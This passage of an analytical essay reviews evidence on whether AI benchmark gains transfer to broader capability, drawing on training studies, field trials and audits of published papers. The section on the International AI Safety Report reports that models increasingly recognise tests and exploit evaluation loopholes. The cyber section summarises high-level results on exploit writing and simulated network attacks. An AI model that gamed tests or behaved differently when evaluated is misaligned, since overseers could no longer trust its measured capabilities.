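| GPQA Diamond (science) | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 65.4 |

The copy trained on long mathematical reasoning gained 34 points on average in mathematics (on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME exam) and 16 points on the three other tests in the table, a ratio of 0.48. This is better evidence of transfer than the earlier ratios, because the original model already scored well above chance in science and on MMLU-Pro, and format can't explain most of a rise from 44% to 63%.

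In the number game, Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game contains no science or programming, yet training on long worked attempts at it improved performance in both more than training on short mathematics solutions did. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned a way of working, such as checking a step and going back when it fails. Scores on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, rose less with the game than with the short mathematics solutions. In another comparison, training on programming problems raised the AIME score from 14.7% to 60.3%, close to the 66.0% from mathematics training.

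This kind of transfer supports claims about untested problems that reward long, careful work, but only when the training data is good enough and the model is large enough. Training on a set of lower-quality mathematics solutions reduced the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 20.4%. The data that raised the 14-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score by nearly 18 points raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by only two, and smaller models gained little or nothing on most tests. Long-reasoning training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the purpose was educational, so a higher reasoning score is not evidence of safer behaviour.

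Part of RL's advantage comes from the amount of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually trains a model on several attempts at each problem, whereas SFT trains it on one solution. They ran SFT on as many attempts as RL had used, about 138,000, including wrong ones. SFT then did as well as RL outside mathematics, and SFT on a mixture of solutions from two models did better.

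Their RL copy gained 8.2 points in mathematics and 10.0 on twelve tests of general reasoning, a transfer ratio of 1.2. But three of those tests contributed about eight of the ten points. On one of the three, MMLU-Pro, the original model scored 9.2%, about what random guessing among ten options would give. Some SFT copies scored around 1%, which suggests that answer format affects the scores in both directions.

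Gains from RL don't always carry over to other tasks either. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a model trained with RL on mathematics gained 1.74 points on mathematics after 100 steps and lost 0.31 points on other tasks. With more training, the gain in mathematics grew, while results on other tasks fell further before levelling off below the starting point. A gain from RL on mathematics alone is therefore weak evidence of general capability until someone has tested the model in other fields.

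### The choice of training subject

Mathematics may be a poor test of transfer because recent base models have already seen so much of it. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models, each on 1,000 problems from one of six areas. Training on questions about tables raised scores on predicting a program's behaviour by 14.6 points, while the same amount of mathematics raised them by 5.0. They found that mathematics was among the least transferable areas, and suggest that further training in it mostly sharpens a skill the model already has.

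Training on an even mixture of all six areas beat training on any single area, on every target. That result supports wider claims about models with varied training, although the mixture included every target area, so the gain isn't all transfer. Even the mixture barely helped on some tasks, and gains differed widely within the area the researchers call logic. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 1% to 25% on zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, but only from 0.1% to 1.0% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI.

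The order of training matters too. In experiments by Yang, Wang and colleagues, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA. Further training on mathematics lowered its score to 25.4%. A model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8%, about 15 points higher than the one trained on the same subjects in the reverse order.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, with open-ended requests. RL on chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved performance on mathematics and code nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. RL with a program checking the answers brought limited gains on open-ended requests, regardless of the prompts used. A gain in conversation may therefore be better evidence of a gain in mathematics than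 the reverse.

### The same preparation for every model

Another kind of experiment gives many models equal preparation and checks whether their rankings on different benchmarks agree more afterwards. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed fine-tuning every model on the same relevant data before comparing them. They argued that one model family can look better than another merely because it has had more practice at the kind of task in the test.

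Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on the same benchmark's test questions. To measure how closely two benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed, they used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

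Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks ordered a pair of models the same way 76% of the time before the fine-tuning and 88% after it. These percentages correspond to correlations of 0.73 and about 0.93. The correlation before fine-tuning is similar to those in the other collections of benchmark scores.

After the fine-tuning, the models' rankings also depended less on the subject of the test. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84, and agreement between mathematics and language understanding rose from 0.52 to 0.72. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models. A little practice on each test shouldn't have aligned the rankings this closely if the models mainly differed in separate abilities. Much of the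 original disagreement between benchmarks probably came from unequal preparation.

The fine-tuning itself could have made the models more alike, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the base models before fine-tuning, measuring how well each predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. Agreement between the ranking from this test and the rankings after fine-tuning averaged 0.78. For models that had already been instruction-tuned, agreement was only 0.51.

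The result still calls for some caution. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and rankings agree more easily across such a wide range. Before fine-tuning, weak models may also score near the guessing level, where their order is mostly chance. Fine-tuning would then improve agreement just by lifting them above that level. Models trained with more computing power also score higher on the shared dimension, so the experiment can't separate general ability from scale. It also doesn't measure transfer between tasks, because every model was fine-tuned for each task before being tested on it.

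Zhang and colleagues measure "potential", by which they mean how well a model does after equal preparation. If one model leads another on a few benchmarks after fine-tuning, a company that plans to train one of them on its own task has good reason to prefer the leader. A user who takes the model as shipped may get quite different results. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th of the 61 models as shipped, one place below a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters. After the fine-tuning it ranked 14th. "Ranked 50th on NQ-Open without fine-tuning" is accurate, and so is a general claim that the model can learn the task well, but neither can replace the other. Outsiders can't easily fine-tune many commercial models, which limits how often anyone can check a claim about their potential.

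### Training for one coding benchmark

SWE-bench measures how well a model fixes reported problems in real software projects, and developers often treat a high score as a sign of general coding ability. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested seven openly released models that other groups had trained for this kind of work. They built three tests from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the benchmark. In these tests, a model had to write a missing piece of code from its description, complete a half-written piece, or find and repair a damaged one. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

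If SWE-bench training improved general coding ability, it should at least have helped with other work on Django. The table compares each model with the one it was trained from.

| Model | Gain on SWE-bench | Average change on the other four tests | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | 30.2 | −11.2 | −0.37 |
| Skywork-SWE | 31.0 | −1.1 | −0.03 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 33.2 | −3.2 | −0.09 |
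| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 27.4 | −1.0 | −0.04 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | 17.2 | −2.1 | −0.12 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 13.4 | −30.2 | −2.25 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 19.2 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons. The paper says that five of the seven models got worse on most tests, but its scores show that only four did. DeepSWE-Preview was the only model that improved on average. Its developers emphasized reinforcement learning, but it also started from a different base model than the other six. Six of the seven models improved at writing missing code, by 0.3 to 4.7 points. Each Django test has only 359 problems and the researchers ran each model once, so chance could explain changes of two or three points.

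Shibaev and colleagues also trained copies of two base models, each on about 3,200 Django examples of a single task. Every copy improved on its own task, but 13 of the 18 scores on other tasks fell. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to complete half-written code raised its completion score from 51% to 64% but cut its score for writing missing code from 53% to 20%. The researchers attribute that drop to overfitting to one output format. Since the model could write missing code before this training, the low score probably understates what it could still do with a different prompt.

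These experiments are good evidence that a model can improve greatly on SWE-bench without improving on related work, but weaker evidence about how useful the models are in practice. On SWE-bench, the models work as agents, searching files and running tools over many steps, while on the Django tests they had to answer in a single reply. Training a model to work in steps may make it worse at single replies but better at other agent tasks, which the study didn't test.

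Shibaev and colleagues accept that a large gap between a leading model and a small one usually reflects a real difference in coding ability, and that gains across many benchmarks are better evidence than a gain on one. They limit their warning to models with similar scores and models tuned for a particular test.

### Which gains support a wider claim

A claim of broad improvement is safer when a capable model has learned to reason at length from correct solutions, or through reinforcement learning on several subjects, and has improved on tests where it already scored well above guessing. Even then, gains on other tasks are usually smaller. In the clearest case, from Ren and colleagues, they were about half the gain in mathematics. A writer who knows only that such a model gained ten points in mathematics could reasonably expect some improvement in science or programming, but not another ten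 points.

Fine-tuning on one task's examples or one benchmark's workflow is the most likely way to raise one score without raising others, especially in a small model. After such training, task-bound wording is accurate until someone tests the model on other tasks. The same applies when a score jumps from below chance, because the model may only have learned to put its answer where the scoring program reads it.

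Most of these experiments used open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Developers of the leading models train for longer and on many more subjects. The advantage of mixed training and the larger gains in stronger models both suggest that the leading models' gains should be broader. But outsiders can rarely find a task that such training left out, which they need to calculate a transfer ratio.

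## Field studies and deployed systems

Unlike the training experiments, field studies examine leading models as released, on work that somebody wanted done. If claim A is correct and scores provide information about untested tasks, models with high scores should also do well at this work.

A model's performance on its own depends on the model and the elicitation. When a person uses the model, the results also depend on whether that person knows what to ask and notices wrong answers. In an organization, they depend on reviewers, customers and budgets as well. A disappointing result may therefore be evidence against the model's general capability, against benchmarks as a measure of that capability, or only against the expectation of a quick economic effect.

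### Breaking into software

Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. For that reason, Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, this is an example of transfer in a leading model, where outsiders can rarely test for it.

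Mythos Preview did much better than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. When Carlini and colleagues had the models turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, the models started from about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and tried to cause the most serious crash they could. Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, and Mythos Preview took full control of ten, all fully patched.

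Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws, which it can't have remembered from its training data. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model found it during a series of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89% of them. But Anthropic chose which reports to send for review, and it couldn't publish details of the flaws that were still unpatched, which were more than 99% of the total, so outsiders could confirm little at the time.

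This is good evidence that the model has the skill, but weaker evidence of where the skill came from. Carlini and colleagues compare the model with its predecessors, not with a copy trained differently. The phrase "did not explicitly train" also leaves open how much security work the general programming data contained. And an exploit is code, so breaking into programs is fairly close to programming. The case supports extending a claim about programming and reasoning to computer security, but gives little support for extending it to law or medicine.

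In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Testing Anthropic's explanation would require comparing this lead with the model's lead in programming and reasoning. Similar leads in all three would fit a general improvement, while a much larger lead in security would suggest a more specific cause.

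A month before the announcement, it would have been accurate to report that Opus 4.6 had produced two exploits in several hundred attempts. A reader who concluded from this that language models were still far from writing exploits reliably would have been wrong within weeks. The steeper curves behind the Epoch Capabilities Index allow for such jumps from near zero.

A whole attack takes more than isolated exploits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an April 2026 test on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

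The AI Security Institute reported in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by at least as much as these two did about 37% of the time. A second simulated network, which includes industrial control systems, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer version completed the attack on that network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. Both versions had the same name, so even a task-bound report has to identify which one was tested.

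The industrial network is also a good example of how to report a failure. When the earlier version failed there in April, the institute explained that it had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial ones. The failure therefore didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, though readers who saw only the test's name and result could easily have thought so.

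The institute itself goes somewhat beyond the test when it concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute draws no conclusion about well-defended networks. It notes that performance was still rising at the test's limit of 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes). An attacker with a larger budget could probably achieve more with the model.

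Scores on short security tasks predict performance on these long attacks fairly well, but not perfectly. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that an openly released model matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but on the simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6. Within computing, the evidence on what models do alone therefore mostly favours claim A.

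### Paid freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, collected mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, video games and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and input files, and trained people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

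Mazeika and colleagues concluded that most economically valuable remote work was "far beyond" the agents' capabilities. The rate has since risen more than sixfold. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, from July 2026, gives these figures:

| Model | Share of projects at professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
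| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

Fable 5's rate is based on 218 of the 240 projects. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would be 14.6%. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is only about five projects. The newest models also ran with stronger agent software, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, so the models don't account for the whole rise. The center is a non-profit that runs the index with the company Scale AI.

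A rate of 16% is strong evidence against the claim that a model with near-perfect scores on hard examinations can do most remote work. It is much weaker evidence against the claim, supported by the correlations, that models with higher benchmark scores are generally more capable than those with lower scores. All three of the newest models beat every earlier one, as expected if progress on benchmarks carries over to paid work. The results are therefore mainly evidence against reading a benchmark percentage as the share of real work a model can do. Rebuilt versions of ImageNet similarly lowered every model's score but kept the ranking.

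The index's scoring also keeps the rate low. A project counts only if the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's, so a version that needs an hour of correction scores the same as one that delivers nothing. Many of the projects produce drawings, sound or video, whereas earlier tests of AI agents concentrated on software and writing, where models were already stronger. Mazeika and colleagues cite research in which models came close to human performance on tasks that many professions share, such as web searches and administrative work. It is accurate to say that AI completed 16% of the projects to a professional standard, but this doesn't show that it was useless for the other 84%.

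Benchmark scores can also overstate general capability. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking with a client or waiting to see whether the work succeeds, and every remaining brief contains enough information to finish the job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even a high score would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

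### Open research questions

Nobody can write a complete brief for a research project, because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do such work, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model can handle. To write its own paper on each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers.

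Both agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors, so even specialists underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

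The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, but dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which in their final reports identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Detecting a weakness and knowing what to do about it seem to be different skills, at least in this setting. A test of how well the same model criticizes papers could therefore be a misleading measure of how well it does research.

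Of the studies in this section, this one is the most direct evidence against a broad claim about a model, in this case that Opus 4.8 could do AI research on its own. It is also evidence against using research engineering benchmarks to measure research ability, because those benchmarks give the agent a fixed number to improve. The agents did the engineering well, so the study is not evidence against claims about engineering.

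Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the original set-up was probably not the main cause. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. If research judgement requires more of the same ability as engineering, those models should do noticeably better. If it is a separate ability, they could improve at engineering and still write papers that get rejected.

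### Uneven abilities and unreliable tests

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar unevenness, calling the capabilities of leading systems "jagged". The systems answer expert questions in mathematics and science, but struggle to count objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. These examples suggest that success at a hard task doesn't mean a system can do everything people find easier, but they aren't evidence against a general factor, because such a factor leaves out any weakness that all models share.

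Bengio and colleagues also report a problem with using tests before release to predict how models behave in use. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Exploiting a loophole can make a score too high, while a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test can score too low. They warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because of this change in behaviour. Both problems make tests less reliable as a measure of capability, but knowing about them isn't enough to determine whether a particular score is too high or too low.

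### Novices in a laboratory

A model's knowledge helps people only if they can get it from the model and use it. Biology is a good field for studying this because leading models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters turned off.

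The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models greatly reducing the completion rate, having no effect or more than doubling it.

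Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without (one-sided p = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. More people in that group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, the researchers also analysed all the tasks together and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

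The task-bound statement that completion did not differ significantly is correct, but the trial doesn't support the general claim that language models don't help novices in the laboratory.

A trial that measures only the final outcome can miss a real improvement in advice. Suppose a procedure has five steps, and each requires both correct advice and a person who carries it out correctly. If the advice is right 90% of the time and people carry it out correctly 60% of the time, the chance of completing the procedure is (0.9 × 0.6)⁵, or 4.6%. Perfect advice raises it only to 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. A trial with about 75 people in each group would usually miss that difference.

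The trial is evidence that written biology tests are a poor measure of what novices gain from models. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, overestimating both the participants' ability and the models' benefit. Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests mislead because experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognize a wrong answer. Of the participants with access to models, 40% never uploaded a picture to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show hand movements.

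Some of the difficulty came from the models, which often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the DNA task. These errors are evidence of limits in the models' capability in mid-2025. Developers have since replaced nearly all of those models, so the trial is poor evidence about what current models can contribute. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

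### From more code to more products

Organizations add further stages between a model's output and what customers use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

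| Stage | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level expected without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their economic model, each stage combines the work it receives with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, where 0 would mean that no replacement is possible.

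For a single stage with fixed human effort and equal weights, this elasticity implies that multiplying the incoming work by m multiplies the output by

(½ m^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3).

In this simplified example, output rises by 24% if a tool increases the amount of incoming code by a factor of 2.8, and by only 26% if the tool supplies unlimited code. Because these results are so close, the number of releases would be a very poor measure of the underlying model's capability. The small increase is evidence only against a quick economic effect.

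Another possible explanation, which would count against the models, is that developers hold back AI-written code because it isn't good enough. Demirer and colleagues can measure quality only indirectly. They found more new apps in three of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hadn't risen in any of them. The data can't show whether the additional apps are poor or customers need time to find them. The study is also observational and excludes software that companies write for their own use.

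Spending can distort results in the opposite direction. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws that 21 notable organizations disclosed after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

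Results from curl, a heavily checked code library, suggest that this explains at least part of the rise. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. This is some evidence against a large improvement in finding flaws, but it isn't evidence about the model's much clearer lead in exploiting them.

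## Published claims and their readers

Claim B is that readers take narrow or failed results as limits on what AI systems can do. Testing it requires evidence about how researchers word their results and what readers conclude from that wording. Researchers have studied the wording much more closely than they have studied readers' conclusions.

### Old failures cited as current limits

Bowman (2021) named the problem and gave it its first full treatment in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, which is about natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. Many of his examples are papers that cite an old failure without naming the system that failed.

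In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to passages from SQuAD, a reading test. The distractions didn't fool people, but the best system in the study scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019 a newer system, XLNet, scored 89 and 69. The shortfall from a perfect score on the altered questions had roughly halved, from 61 points to 31, although XLNet still lost 20 points to the distractions. Papers from 2020 still cited the 2017 result as a finding about current deep learning systems in general. It would have been accurate to write that distractions still hurt the best systems, but much less than in 2017.

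Bowman also randomly sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a leading NLP conference in 2021. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that works with nearly the same code, scored 96%. Anyone who reviews such papers will compare the newest systems' successes with the failures of much older ones, and may come to doubt the successes.

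Some underclaims come from misreading an argument rather than from a model's age. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it. Their argument is not a prediction of how well such a system will translate or answer questions, though several later papers cite it as one.

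Other papers misread adversarial test sets, which consist of questions that a particular model got wrong. If testers search until they have found 1,000 questions that a model misses, it will score 0% on them whether its overall accuracy is 95% or 99.9%. Another model with 95% overall accuracy but unrelated mistakes would score about 95% on the same questions. Researchers have nevertheless cited low scores on such sets as evidence that language models ignore negation.

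These examples establish that underclaiming occurs, including in influential papers. But Bowman went looking for them, so they can't show how common it is.

Bowman argues that underclaiming weakens warnings about real harm. A company that screens job applications with a language model can see whether the model is useful. If researchers say the model doesn't understand language, the company has little reason to believe them when they add that it is biased, even if they are right. Bowman also worries that underclaiming will leave people unprepared for more capable systems. The argument about trust is plausible, but he supports it by reasoning about incentives and doesn't measure the effect.

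Bowman's explanation of why researchers underclaim is more open to dispute. The first version of his paper, *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* (2021), attributed underclaiming to an effort to avoid reinforcing hype. In an online discussion of it, one critic accepted the examples but thought ordinary academic incentives explained them better. Researchers who present a new method benefit when existing methods look bad, and they need an unsolved problem to justify their work. Many also copy citations from earlier papers without checking them. It would be odd for researchers worried about hype to play down language technology and then announce a system that overcomes the limitation in the same paper. One of Bowman's examples fits this account, since it cites Bender and Koller to motivate a new training technique. The revised version says only that underclaiming is often a response to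 hype.

The best remedy for underclaiming depends on its cause. Researchers who underclaim to counter hype might stop if they learned that it does harm. If the cause is carelessness or competition, reporting rules enforced by editors are more likely to work.

### An audit of 18,574 papers

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far published evaluations fall behind the best available models. They searched for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and included 18,574 that tested named language models in medicine, law, programming, education and other applied fields. A language model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and the researchers coded a sample by hand to check the results.

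For each paper, researchers subtracted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of the best model it tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing. Across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate this gap, the median was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 8 points higher than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available.

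The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 if they assumed a year. The best available model gained about 12.5 points a year over this period, so moving the assumed test date back by a year removes most of a year's progress from the gap.

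In the 746 papers that stated their test date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points. This figure doesn't rely on estimated test dates, but those papers may not be typical. Medical papers gave a date much more often than programming papers (28% against 5%), and researchers careful enough to report the date may also choose newer models. The audit therefore gives strong evidence that the typical paper tests a model behind the best one, but much weaker evidence that the model is nearly a generation behind.

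The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, with a 95% interval from 3.75 to 4.45. Since the best model gained 12.5 points a year, the models in published papers improved at roughly two-thirds of that pace. In early 2026, the best model in a paper was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The gap grew under every assumption the researchers tried, though the rate varied with the assumed delay.

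Gringras and Salahshoor recorded whether each abstract stated its conclusion about the tested models or about AI as a class. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts stated it about AI as a class, with a 95% interval from 47.3% to 57.9%. This estimate corrects for errors in the automatic coding, which missed about a quarter of the class-wide conclusions in the hand-coded sample. The two human coders disagreed on some abstracts, and the estimate is 50.2% using only one coder's labels and 58.6% using only the other's. The odds of a class-wide conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

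Few papers gave the details a reader would need to narrow such a conclusion. Among papers on reasoning models, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether the researchers had turned the reasoning mode on.

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They didn't repeat any of the studies with better models, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. The newest models may also fail at some tasks.

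The figure of 52.5% includes positive conclusions, such as "AI shows promise in tutoring", so it isn't a rate of underclaiming either. If outdated models were the main source of pessimism, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the best. Gringras and Salahshoor predicted this pattern but found no sign of it. The gap between the tested model and the best was 0.29 points smaller in negative papers than in positive ones, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger.

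Equal gaps can still make the literature too pessimistic overall. Bowman points out that developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next and try to eliminate failures. A positive conclusion about an old model is therefore likely to hold for its successors, while a negative one may not. Researchers would have to repeat a sample of the negative studies with current models to find out how much pessimism this causes.

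### Two scores for one model

A published failure, even by a current model, may be weak evidence of what the model can do, because the result also depends on elicitation. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which makes the test, reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the day of the model's launch.

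The scores come from two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model retains between steps. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history instead of dropping it. The table gives Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before each move.

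| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the difference is 36 points. Astra scored 34 points higher with its memory preserved and reasoning effort set to none than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The scores also take into account how many actions the model needed compared with people, so they aren't the percentage of games solved.

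OpenAI had described the cause in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same test. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history became long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed a similar effect. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

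The title of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. Sol scored only 38.3% with very similar memory settings, so those settings alone can't account for Astra's near-perfect score. The comparison is rough, because Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's from a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that most of the ability belongs to the model.

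Both of Astra's scores are correct. The lower one measures how well the model performs when it must decide what to write down for later, and the higher one measures how well it learns the games when it keeps its reasoning. A reader who saw only the lower score could conclude that Astra is bad at learning new games, although its main weakness was keeping useful notes.

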